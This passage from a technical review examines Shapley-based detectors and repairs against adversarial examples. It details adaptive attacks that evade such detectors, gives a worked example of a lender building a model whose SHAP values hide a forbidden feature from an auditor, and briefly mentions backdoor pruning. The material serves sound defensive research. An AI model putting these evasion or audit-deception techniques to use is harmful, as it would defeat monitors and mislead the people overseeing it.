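At the largest budget, the gains were about 25 points against FGSM and 34 against PGD. Dong and colleagues also compared the scheme with adversarial training and with random smoothing, which adds random noise to the signals. Adversarial training on PGD examples was competitive against PGD at its training budget of 0.025, but it held up less well as the budget grew. SHAP-AFT was fine-tuned on examples with the same budget, but it coped better with attacks stronger than those in its training set.

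On the Carlini-Wagner attack, SHAP-AFT beat the other defences by more than 20 points. This comparison is less fair, because Dong and colleagues fine-tuned SHAP-AFT on Carlini-Wagner examples, while the adversarially trained classifiers used only FGSM, BIM or PGD examples. SHAP-AFT's advantage may come largely from training on the attack it was tested against.

Removing points does seem to help. Fine-tuning on the full signals gave significantly lower accuracy, averaged over the four attacks, and the gap widened as the attacks grew stronger. However, Dong and colleagues did not test removing random points, which might also help, because any change to the signal's length changes the network and may spoil a perturbation computed for the old one. Their algorithm generates the attacked signals before it fine-tunes the network, so the results don't cover an attacker who targets the fine-tuned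 network.

### Do labelled and unlabelled signals suffer the same attack?

SHAP-AFT finds harmful points in labelled signals and deletes the same points from unlabelled ones, on the assumption that both have suffered the same attack. As evidence, Dong and colleagues present confusion matrices, which count how often the classifier mistakes each modulation type for another, and these look similar for labelled and unlabelled signals. But the researchers attacked both sets themselves, and two samples from one dataset under one attack should produce similar mistakes. The comparison suggests that a small labelled sample can represent a larger set, but it can't show that a real attacker would treat the two sets alike.

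The transmitter sends the labelled signals before the real ones so that the attacker disturbs both on the way. An attacker who recognised the labelled signals could leave them alone, and the receiver would then learn nothing about the attack. A cleverer attacker could perturb them so that the receiver deletes useful points. The arrangement also requires a cooperative transmitter, whereas Dong and colleagues describe modulation classification as a technique that works without such cooperation. One of their examples is the surveillance of illegal signals, whose transmitters have no reason to send labelled samples.

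A direct test would apply one attack to the labelled signals and a different one to the rest. In the closest experiment, Dong and colleagues fine-tune on one attack and average the accuracy over four, but they don't specify which attack they applied to the labelled signals.

When the transmitter does cooperate, the scheme needs few labelled signals. Reducing their number from 330 to 40 barely changed accuracy at budgets up to 0.075, and lowered it by about 9% at 0.1.

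### Removing filters that an attack relies on

Instead of editing each input, a defender can edit the network once. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the filters of an image classifier as the players. A filter is a unit that scans the image, or the output of an earlier layer, for one pattern. Inception-v3 has 17,216 of them before its final layer. To make a filter absent, Ghorbani and Zou fix its output at its average over a set of validation images. The value of a subset is

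$$V(S)=\text{attack success rate}-\text{accuracy on clean images},$$

where both rates belong to the network with only the filters in $S$ active. By additivity, a filter's Shapley value is its contribution to attack success minus its contribution to clean accuracy. A filter that adds 3 points to attack success and 1 point to accuracy scores 2, so it is a candidate for removal. One that adds 5 and 6 points scores −1 and stays.

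Ghorbani and Zou estimate these values by sampling random orders, with two shortcuts. First, they remove filters one at a time from the complete network, stop once its performance has collapsed, after about 10% of the filters, and count all later contributions as zero. Second, they stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut reduces the computation roughly tenfold. Because performance collapses so early, the scores depend almost entirely on nearly complete networks, so in practice they reflect the highest-order components of the Shapley value.

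The attack was PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen target class for each image. Removing the 16 filters with the highest scores, fewer than one in a thousand of all filters, cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

With a success rate of 0.1% for the attack, the pruned network could still label many of the images wrongly, because random predictions across ImageNet's 1,000 classes would also match a randomly chosen target 0.1% of the time. Ghorbani and Zou do report that the network classified a large portion of the images correctly.

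More importantly, the attacker had computed the perturbations for the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that pruning is not an effective defence against a new white-box attack built with knowledge of the removed filters, though they give no success rate for such an attack. An attacker can find another perturbation that works through the remaining 17,200 filters, so the vulnerability evidently isn't confined to the 16 that were removed.

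The repair worked somewhat better against black-box attacks. Perturbations built on other architectures, which were not used in the scoring, succeeded 37% less often on average. Ghorbani and Zou suggest pruning as a quick repair against such attacks.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their scores with neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to units inside the network. They had to remove 20 filters chosen by conductance to reduce attack success by the same amount, and clean accuracy fell to 53.2%. Choosing filters by Shapley value therefore reduced clean accuracy much less. It would also be useful to remove 16 random filters and measure attack success, since even a small change to the network might spoil a perturbation tailored to it. Removing 20 random filters didn't change clean accuracy, but Ghorbani and Zou don't report its effect on the attack.

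Later systems apply similar scores in other ways. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses SHAP to locate the faulty parts of a network and then searches for better settings without gradients. It lists the computation needed for Shapley estimation as its main limitation, especially for large models. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) prunes neurons to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Pruning may suit backdoors better, because the attacker has to choose the trigger in advance and can't easily adapt it to the pruned network.

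### Masking neurons for each input

A defender can also choose which neurons to switch off separately for each input. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, do this in networks that have already had adversarial training. Successful attacks on these networks reduced the activations of neurons important to the true class by 33% on average, and raised those of neurons important to the wrong class by about as much. Kulkarni and Weng try to limit this shift by keeping only the neurons important to the predicted class.

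For each class, the defence first ranks the neurons in the penultimate layer by how much the class's raw score falls when each neuron is set to zero, averaged over images of that class. In a standard ResNet-18, only averaging and a linear layer follow, so these leave-one-out scores equal Shapley values with a baseline of zero. To classify an image, the defence runs the network once with a little random noise added to get a provisional label. It then runs the network again with almost only that label's top 50 neurons active.

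If the provisional label is wrong, the mask keeps the wrong neurons, so Kulkarni and Weng include attacks that exploit this weakness. They count an image as correct only if it survives all nine attacks, three against the masked network and six built against the network without masks. The table gives results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | Accuracy under all nine attacks |
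|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| With random masks | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| With leave-one-out masks | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |

The comparison with random masks shows that the choice of neurons matters; the filter-removal experiment lacks such a control. The gain is small, though, and falls from 3.4 points to 1.8 in the harder test. Without the noise in the first run, the gain under all nine attacks disappears. Masking can therefore modestly supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

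### Comparison with adversarial training

The repairs differ from adversarial training in what they cost and what they require:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Computation | Known attacks needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Usually lower | New adversarial examples throughout training; nothing extra per input | Yes, for training |
| Random pixel dropping | Not reported | A simple edit to each input | No |
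| SHAP-AFT | Up to about 3 points lower | Attributions for 330 signals and a short fine-tuning; a detector run for every input | Yes, plus labelled signals that suffered the current attack |
| Removing 16 filters | 7 points lower | Scoring thousands of filters once; nothing extra per input | Yes, for scoring |
| Leave-one-out masks | About half a point lower at most on CIFAR-10 | 28 minutes to rank 512 neurons; two runs per input | Not for the masks, but the network has had adversarial training |

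SHAP-AFT protects clean accuracy by not altering most clean signals. Its detector recognises about 97% of them and sends them to the original classifier, so the repair can spoil at most the other 3%. However, attacked signals the detector misses also go to the original classifier unrepaired.

The loss of accuracy is harder to justify for filter removal. The pruned Inception-v3 labels 67% of clean ImageNet images correctly. One of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s that Kulkarni and Weng tested reaches 64.1%, and still labels 34.6% correctly under their combined attacks with a budget of 4/255. The networks and budgets differ, so the comparison is rough. But the ResNet-50 keeps some accuracy when the attacker targets it directly, and Ghorbani and Zou don't claim that the pruned network does.

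Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Kulkarni and Weng say that TRADES, a strong method, takes 150 to 200 times as much. That seems high if it refers only to generating the adversarial examples, since an attack with ten gradient steps would multiply the work per training step by about 11. Some of the difference may come from longer training.

Scoring filters also takes a lot of computation, although deleting them takes no time. For the simpler task of finding the filters that matter most for accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou used 100 machines with 12 processor cores each for 21 hours, or about 25,000 core-hours. By their description, this involved up to 4.5 million evaluations of the network on 128 images each, although they give the total as 45 million passes. Scoring filters for vulnerability also requires evaluating the network on attacked images. If the defender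 repeats the scoring after each new attack, every round could take another day on the cluster, whereas the attack in their experiment took 30 gradient steps per image.

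## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the attacks described so far target the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector needs a change $\delta$ that meets three conditions at once:

$$f(x+\delta)\neq c,\qquad D(x+\delta)\le\tau,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The attacker has to change the class, keep the detector's score $D$ at or below $\tau$, the threshold above which it raises an alarm, and stay within the perturbation budget. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing any defence. The attacker starts only after the defender has settled every detail of the defence, and may use all of them.

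A detector shrinks the set of perturbations that work, but it protects the system only if the attacker can't find one of those that remain. Suppose a network labels an image "cat" when the sum of two activations, $a_1+a_2$, exceeds 4, and both activations have a mean of 1. Normal cats produce about 2.5 in each neuron, so each neuron's attribution is 1.5. A standard attack on a picture of a car might push $a_1$ to 6 and leave $a_2$ at 0. The attributions are then 5 and −1, which no normal cat produces. An attacker who knows about the detector would aim for 2.5 in both neurons, which would give the same attributions as a normal cat. Whether a small change to the pixels can do this depends on the earlier layers. We can't find out by testing standard attacks, because they aren't designed to produce such activations.

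### The gradient of a SHAP value

Fidel and colleagues expect adaptive attacks on their detector to be difficult because the SHAP computation, as they put it, "is not differentiable". If that were true, an attacker couldn't calculate how to move each pixel to lower the detector's score. For their own detector, it is mostly wrong. Under the linear-layer formula, the gradient of neuron $i$'s attribution for class $j$ is

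$$\frac{\partial\phi_{ij}}{\partial x}=w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}.$$

The right-hand side contains only a fixed weight and the gradient of an activation, which PGD already computes to get the gradient of the class score. The second network, which uses the signature to flag adversarial inputs, is also differentiable, since Fidel and colleagues trained it by gradient descent.

DeepSHAP's rules for deeper layers are piecewise differentiable. For a ReLU with a baseline input of −1, the Rescale multiplier is 0 if the actual input $h$ is negative and $h/(h+1)$ if it is positive. This multiplier is differentiable everywhere except at $h=0$, like the ReLU. The standard software may not return the derivative, but an attacker can implement the rule separately. KernelSHAP is even easier to differentiate. Once the masks are fixed, each attribution is a weighted sum of the network's outputs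 on the masked inputs, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients.

The spread that Yang and colleagues measure in ML-LOO looks harder to differentiate because it involves sorting. But if features $j$ and $k$ have the scores at the 75th and 25th percentiles, the output for the unmasked image cancels out:

$$\mathrm{IQR}=\phi_j-\phi_k=f(x_{(k)})_c-f(x_{(j)})_c.$$

The gradient therefore depends on only two masked images. The choice of pair changes as the attack proceeds, so an attacker might prefer to minimise the standard deviation of the scores, which changes more smoothly. The attacker doesn't need to do even this against the one-layer version, because a very confident mistake already evades it.

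Some detectors contain steps without a useful gradient. Saito and Wang's random forest changes its output in jumps, and so do bitmaps of critical neurons. Detectors based on gradients or integrated gradients raise a different problem, because the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each small region of the input space, so its own derivative is zero almost everywhere.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes standard ways for an attacker to get usable gradients despite a defence. The attacker can run the real defence to get its output but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average gradients over many random draws. The attacker can also query the system at nearby inputs and estimate the gradient from the differences in output.

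One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied replaced ReLUs with a function designed to destroy gradients. Its developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr's team averaged over many nearby inputs and reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%.

Randomness can also create a new weakness. Another of the thirteen defences, a classifier that samples random internal values, misclassified unaltered test images 5–10% of the time when given them repeatedly. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. A detector that draws new KernelSHAP masks for every submission might similarly pass a borderline image on the third or fourth try.

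SHAP can also help the attacker. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) describes a white-box attack that uses SHAP values to decide how to change each input. In tests on four datasets, it caused misclassifications more reliably than FGSM, particularly when the network's gradients were hidden. FGSM is a weak baseline, but the result is another reason not to rely on hidden gradients for protection.

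### Copying the internal signals of a normal image

A limited search found no published adaptive attack on SHAP signatures or on ML-LOO. The closest evidence comes from detectors that use a network's internal signals without computing attributions.

An attacker doesn't need the gradient of such a detector if the altered image produces the same internal signals as a normal image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how much the differences between the raw class scores change. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and they had also tested an attack that allowed for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a normal image from another class and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector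 caught 17% of the images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

They attribute the original 71.4% to the unusual confidence levels that standard attacks produce. Carlini-Wagner examples lie very close to the boundary between two classes, while PGD examples have very high confidence. A detector can learn to flag both extremes, but an adaptive attacker can aim for ordinary confidence. ML-LOO may have the same weakness, because the version trained on mixed confidence levels missed most of the lower-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples.

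Matching raw scores would not be enough to fool Fidel and colleagues' detector. If the signature explains raw scores, the 64 attributions for each class add up to that class's score minus its average. An attacker who copies the ten scores therefore makes the ten totals look normal, but the 640 individual attributions can still look abnormal. To copy the whole signature, the attacker has to match the 64 activations.

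Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, come close to doing that. Their attack alters many images together, pushing each towards its target class while reducing the statistical distance between the activations of the altered images and those of normal images from the target classes. They first applied it to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. A detector that tests sets of images for unusual activations in that layer caught standard attacks perfectly with sets of 50 images, but flagged only 1% of sets of 100 images from the new attack.

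When the attack targeted a single layer, detectors that used earlier layers still flagged 80–100% of the sets, so Kaya and colleagues extended it to all layers at once. The extended attack succeeded on 97% of the images, and the detection rate was between 0% and 3% at every layer. Using attributions from more layers may therefore not stop an adaptive attacker.

Kaya and colleagues also tested four published detectors that check one image at a time. The table shows the share of normal images that each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. A detector that flagged images at random would also flag 95% of normal images.

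| Detector | PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Density of penultimate-layer activations | 40% | 95% |
| Gaussian mixtures for each class, penultimate layer | 34% | 92% |
| Raw scores under noise | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours at all layers | 83% | 90% |

None of the four uses attributions, but much of the argument still applies to them when the final layer is linear. The signature is a function of the activations, so if the activations of attacked images had exactly the same distribution as those of normal images with the same label, their signatures would too, and no detector could do better than chance. Kaya and colleagues match the distributions only approximately, and a detector trained on signatures might pick up the remaining differences. The argument is weaker for ML-LOO and for attributions to pixels, because those depend on the network's response to masked images or on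 its gradients, which the attack isn't designed to match.

Keeping the classifier secret helped the defence. When Kaya and colleagues built the attack images on one ResNet-50 and submitted them to another, the attack succeeded only 46% of the time, and the best layer's detector flagged 84% of sets of 100 images. In the white-box test, the best layer's detector flagged 3% of sets.

### The dispute over AmI

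AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is a detector of adversarial images for face recognition that Guanhong Tao and colleagues presented in 2018. They assumed that a correct decision should depend on features people recognise, such as eyes, noses and mouths. To find the neurons that respond to the nose, for example, they swapped noses between photographs and recorded which activations changed. They also kept the nose while changing the rest of the face and recorded which activations stayed the same. Neurons that passed both tests are called "witnesses". AmI makes a copy of the network in which witnesses are stronger and other neurons weaker, and flags an image if the copy and the original identify different people.

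AmI is relevant by analogy, because it also treats a decision made for unusual reasons as a sign of attack. It doesn't compute Shapley values or divide the output among neurons in any other way.

In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concludes that the defence is not robust. For each image, he generated high-confidence adversarial examples against the original network, targeting a random wrong identity each time, until AmI failed to flag one. This worked for every image with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01. AmI detected none of the resulting images, but wrongly flagged 9.9% of normal ones.

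Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence. This is true of each attempt, but the attacker uses AmI's answers to decide when to stop. The median number of attempts was 25. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, and a test with one attempt per image would show a detection rate of about 97%. So a high detection rate in an ordinary test and Carlini's 0% can both be right. An operator could block a user after several alarms, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who practises on a private copy of the system.

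Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, object that Carlini counted only images on which both networks make the same mistake. This does not undermine the attack, because those are the images that get past AmI, and the search shows that an attacker can always find one. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz are right that "detection rate" is an odd name for a figure calculated only from images chosen because AmI missed them.

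Their other objection concerns a setting called $\beta$, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses. It multiplies a witness's activation $v$ by

$$2.15-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)},$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the lowest witness activation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For an activation three standard deviations above the minimum, the factor is 1.20 at the default setting of 60 and 1.60 at a setting of 5. A lower $\beta$ therefore changes the copied network more and makes disagreement more likely.

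Ma and colleagues reproduced Carlini's 0% detection rate at the default setting. When they lowered $\beta$ to 5, AmI caught all the examples it had missed. They also concluded that AmI's developers must have changed the setting to get their published results, because at the default AmI caught only 19% of one kind of patch attack, not the published 97%. To match the published figures, they had to set $\beta$ to 8 for patches, 12 for FGSM, 14 for BIM and 16.5 or 19 for printed glasses. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose the setting to suit it.

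In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) report other effects of reducing $\beta$ to 5, based on the outcomes for 6,705 altered images they produced with Carlini's code.

| Original network's answer | AmI's verdict | $\beta=60$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not flagged | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
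| Wrong | Not flagged | 3 | 0 |

At the lower setting, AmI flagged every misclassified image, but also 92% of the correctly classified ones. A detector that flagged everything would have done about as well. The correctly classified images are failed attacks rather than untouched photographs, so 92% isn't AmI's false-positive rate on normal faces. But Ma and Ye label the flagged ones false positives and still present the change as a success for detection.

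Another problem with the counts is that the original network's share of wrong answers rises from 0.3% to 20% between the two columns, even though the setting affects only the copied network. Ma and Ye don't explain this, or why the first column covers only 4,264 images. They also found that AmI's result for some faces depended on the operating system and the software library, although they show only a few images for each combination.

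Neither re-examination shows that AmI withstands an adaptive attacker. The 100% detection rate comes from examples that Carlini's method produced against the default setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sets the standard that a defence changed after an attack must be tested against a new attack on the changed version, and neither study runs such a test.

### ExAD and the cost of fooling several methods

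A defender can also compute several kinds of attribution and raise an alarm if any of them looks abnormal. *ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses five methods: integrated gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. The last three use special rules to pass relevance scores backwards through the network. ExAD has a separate detector for each combination of method and class, so ten classes require 50 detectors.

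None of ExAD's five methods estimates the ordinary Shapley value, though integrated gradients comes close, so these results, too, apply to SHAP detectors only by analogy.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, ExAD detected 98–100% of the adversarial examples made without knowledge of the defence and wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of normal images. Some of these attacks were easy to detect. BIM, for example, had a perturbation budget of 0.3 even on CIFAR-10, nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

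Vardhan and colleagues then built an adaptive attack on one method at a time. It starts from an adversarial example, picks a normal image of the target class whose attribution map passes the detector, and adjusts the example until its map resembles that one. The loss is

$$\|h(x'')-h_t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x'')-f(x')\|^2,$$

where $x'$ is the first adversarial example, $x''$ the adjusted one, $h(x'')$ its attribution map and $h_t$ the map to copy. The second term keeps the wrong label in place. To get a useful gradient, they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while running the attack.

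The detector for the attacked method usually failed. When the attack targeted gradient times input, for instance, that method's detector caught only 19% of the examples. The other four detectors made up for most of these failures. Averaged over the three datasets, ExAD as a whole still caught 88.6% when the attack targeted pattern attribution, the worst case for the defender, and 99.7% when it targeted integrated gradients.

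Even with an 88.6% detection rate, an attacker who can try repeatedly may well succeed. About 95% of the adjusted examples still fooled the classifier, so roughly 11% of attempts fooled both the classifier and ExAD. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Attempts on the same photograph probably aren't independent, but the attacker can vary them by changing the target class, the map to copy or the method to attack.

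Vardhan and colleagues also tried to fool all five methods at once. They first used the same target map for every method, which worked only for methods related to the one that had produced the map. They then gave each method its own target map, but the methods' maps hardly moved towards these targets, and the program often ran out of memory. They conclude that attacking several methods together is considerably difficult.

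That conclusion is premature, because a solution may exist that this attack didn't find. Tramèr and colleagues warn that losses with many terms are hard to minimise and recommend fewer terms and simpler goals. To evade ExAD, an attacker only needs each detector to score its map as normal, which doesn't require copying five complete maps. The five methods also overlap. When the attack targeted LRP, the detector for guided backpropagation caught only 18% of the examples, even though the attack didn't target that method.

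Computing time is a more convincing obstacle. An attack on integrated gradients took about eight minutes per image, compared with about one minute for gradient times input. Attacking a SHAP estimate that uses many background images could take even longer. This would slow down an attacker who needs thousands of images, but probably not one who needs a single image to get past a face-recognition gate.

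### Adversarial training against attacks on explanations

Other research aims to protect the explanation itself, because analysts may rely on it. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that change only the prediction, only the explanation, or both. They study GradCAM, which makes a heat map from the activations of a network's last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients. GradCAM isn't a Shapley method either.

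On undefended ResNet-20 classifiers for CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the best attack tested changed every prediction but barely changed the heat maps. The mean squared difference between old and new maps was 0.001, whereas seven people who judged whether a map resembled a target square tended to accept differences up to 0.084.

An unchanged heat map wouldn't necessarily fool a detector, since a car's attributions may look odd for an image labelled "cat". The attack that changes both the label and the map is more relevant. It gave the image a wrong label and, in 99.3% of cases, also made the map show the square, which looks nothing like a normal explanation. If an attacker can impose a square, imposing the typical map of another class is probably not much harder.

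The same experiments show how easily a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. Hahnemann and colleagues first increased the error on the true class while trying to preserve the explanation. The classifiers still labelled 62.8% of the images correctly, because the pressure to become ever more confident in a wrong answer overwhelmed the goal of preserving the explanation. When the attack instead targeted the most likely wrong class, the same classifiers' accuracy fell to zero. A developer who had stopped at the first attack would have reported robustness that didn't exist.

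Attacks that change only the explanation also threaten detectors. An attacker can flood the operator with alarms by submitting images that the classifier labels correctly but whose attributions look abnormal. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that ExAD may flag such images. If the operator responds by raising the threshold or switching the detector off, real attacks become easier.

Hahnemann and colleagues use adversarial training to defend against all these attacks. They compared three ordinary versions, which train only on attacks on the prediction, with extended versions that also train on attacks on the explanation, and with defences designed specifically for explanations. Ordinary adversarial training was already very effective against attacks on explanations. It did better than the dedicated defences and ran about six times faster than the extended versions. When only the prediction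 was attacked, it raised accuracy from 0% to over 40%, while the two dedicated defences that don't train on adversarial examples stayed below 10%.

All the methods tested reduced accuracy on clean images by 5 to 22 percentage points. The original classifiers were about 92% accurate, so between one in eight and nearly one in three clean images would get a wrong label. The experiments cover one small architecture, one dataset and one explanation method, and they don't include a detector.

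A network that gave every image the same explanation would resist manipulation perfectly, but its explanations would be worthless. Hahnemann and colleagues therefore also measure how much training changes the explanations of clean images. A detector's developer should do the same, because attributions that never change carry no information about an attack.

Other experiments support combining detection with a robust classifier. Against an adversarially trained network, with a budget of 0.03, Kaya and colleagues' attack on all layers succeeded on 42% of images, down from 97%. The detector flagged 37% of sets of 300 images, up from 6%. Tramèr and colleagues only partly defeated a defence that gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. At a false-positive rate of 5%, their attack cut one version's accuracy from a claimed 30% to 11%, and another's from 55% to 37%. But even 37% accuracy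 was less than adversarial training achieves for an ordinary classifier without a detector.

### A model owner who deceives an auditor

So far, the defender has controlled the classifier and the attacker has controlled the input. In an audit, the attacker can be the one who controls the classifier. A lender, for example, might want to hide from a regulator that its model uses a forbidden feature, and can design the model to give misleading SHAP values without using an adversarial example.

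SHAP's mixed records can be as impossible here as they are in network traffic, and a model that recognises them can treat them differently from real ones. Suppose each applicant has three features: $g=1$ for living in a certain district, $q=1$ for having an existing loan, and $s$ for the number of these two that apply. Real records always satisfy $s=g+q$. The lender's model follows two rules:

- If $s=g+q$, refuse everyone with $g=1$.
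- Otherwise, refuse everyone with $q=1$.

The auditor asks why the model refused the applicant $(g,q,s)=(1,1,2)$ and uses $(0,0,0)$ as the baseline. Of the eight subsets of features, only the empty and full subsets give real records. In the other six, the model refuses exactly when $q$ is present. The output is therefore 1 with $q$ and 0 without it in all eight cases, so the exact Shapley values are 1 for the existing loan and 0 for the district, although the district alone decides the outcome for every real applicant.

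Running the model on real records would help. The applicants $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ have one "yes" each, and the model rejects only the one from the district. More accurate SHAP estimates wouldn't help, because the SHAP values here are already exact. A company that uses SHAP to protect its own classifier faces this threat only if someone else supplied the classifier.

### What a credible evaluation needs

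Almost all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already been through an adaptive test by their own developers. It is therefore not enough for a paper to mention adaptive attacks. For a detector based on attributions, the following tests would be the most informative:

1. Fix the rules before the attack starts. The developers should state the distance, the budget, what the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and how many false alarms the operator accepts. AmI's developers gave no perturbation limit, and Carlini had to ask them for one. If they later change a setting, they should attack the new version from scratch.

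2. Attack the classifier and the detector together, and aim at the detector's actual score. For SHAP signatures, this means differentiating through the linear-layer formula or DeepSHAP's rules. A separate attack should copy the activations of a normal image from another class, which avoids the attributions altogether.

3. Count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector stays silent. Report the result for the best attack on each image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. If one attack works on images 1 to 4 out of ten and another on images 5 to 8, each has a success rate of 40%, but someone who can use both has a success rate of 80%.

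4. Check that the attack itself works. With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the image with an ordinary photograph of another class, which the detector should pass as often as any other normal image. If the attack does much worse than that, it is faulty. More computation should also make little difference to the result. When Tramèr and colleagues gave their attack on the adversarially trained detectors more steps and more starting points, accuracy fell by only one further percentage point.

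5. Try methods that don't need gradients. If an attack that only queries the system does better than one with full access to its gradients, the gradients are probably misleading, and the gradient attack says little about robustness.

6. Compare the whole system with adversarial training alone. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 32% accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attack when its developers combined it with adversarial training. The same architecture with adversarial training alone kept over 40%, so the extra component had made the system worse.

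7. Run the same adaptive attack on a detector that uses the raw activations, and on one that uses only the classifier's confidence. If they hold up equally well, any robustness doesn't come from the Shapley values.

8. Release the code, the trained weights and every setting, so that other people can attack the system too. Even a careful test covers only the attacks that someone thought of, and ruling out the rest would take a proof.

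## What can be proved about detection

Two theorems are relevant to detectors that use attributions. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives conditions under which the features an attacker altered must be among those with the highest attributions. This theorem applies only to an unusual type of classifier, and its published proof has gaps. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to turn a detector that is robust to perturbations of a given size into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half that size. This result applies to most detectors and gives a reason to doubt many published detection rates.

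### Voting on random subsets

EnsembleSHAP explains classifiers that use the random subspace method:

1. Draw a random subset of $k$ of the input's $d$ features and replace all the others with a blank symbol.
2. Run a base classifier on the result and record its label as one vote.
3. Repeat this for, say, 1,000 subsets and return the label with the most votes.

An attacker who can alter only a few features has a hard time against this classifier, because many subsets leave out all the altered ones. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, derive a guarantee from this. If a subset contains no altered feature, the base classifier gets the same input as before and votes the same way. Altering $T$ features can therefore change at most a share

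$$q_T=1-\binom{d-T}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

of the votes. With subsets of 45 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, $q_8$ is 0.38, so a class with more than 88% of the votes keeps its majority whichever eight pixels the attacker alters. Even a unanimous vote protects against no more than 11 altered pixels. Levine and Feizi's classifier was about 97% accurate at this setting, and the guarantee covered eight pixels or more for over half of the test images. Smaller subsets miss the altered pixels more often, but they also contain less information. With only five pixels per subset, accuracy fell to about 32%.

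An attacker who alters more features than this guarantee covers may change the prediction. EnsembleSHAP is meant to show which features were responsible.

### Importance scores from the same votes

EnsembleSHAP divides each vote for the winning label equally among the $k$ features in the subset. A feature's importance is its average share:

$$\alpha_i=\frac1k\Pr(i\in z\text{ and }h(z)=\hat y)=\frac1d\Pr(h(z)=\hat y\mid i\in z),$$

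where $z$ is a random subset, $h(z)$ the base classifier's vote and $\hat y$ the winning label. The scores of all features add up to the winner's share of the votes.

A four-word review (words A to D) has six two-word subsets. Suppose AB, AC, AD and BC vote "positive", while BD and CD vote "negative", so "positive" wins by four votes to two. A is in three of the winning pairs, B and C are in two each, and D is in one. The table compares the importance scores with the Shapley values of the same voting classifier.

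| Word | Winning pairs | Importance score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| B | 2 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| C | 2 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| D | 1 | 0.083 | −0.236 |

In the Shapley calculation, the value of a set of words is the share of "positive" votes among the pairs within it. A set with fewer than two words has no pairs, so Wang and Jia treat the vote as a random guess and give the set a value of 0.5.

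The importance scores are not Shapley values. They are never negative, and a word that makes no difference still gets credit for the winning subsets it happens to be in, so they lack the null-player property. However, Wang and Jia prove that they always rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values do. The connection is even closer than that. Working through the sums gives

$$\phi_i=\frac{p-1/C}{d}+\frac{kd}{d-k}\Bigl(\sum_{j=k}^{d-1}\frac1j\Bigr)\Bigl(\alpha_i-\frac pd\Bigr),$$

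where $p$ is the winner's share of the votes and $C$ the number of classes. For word A, this is $0.042+\tfrac{10}{3}(0.250-0.167)=0.319$. Wang and Jia describe these Shapley values as hard to compute, but anyone who has the importance scores can get them with a line of arithmetic. The shortcut works only because of how this particular value function averages over subsets.

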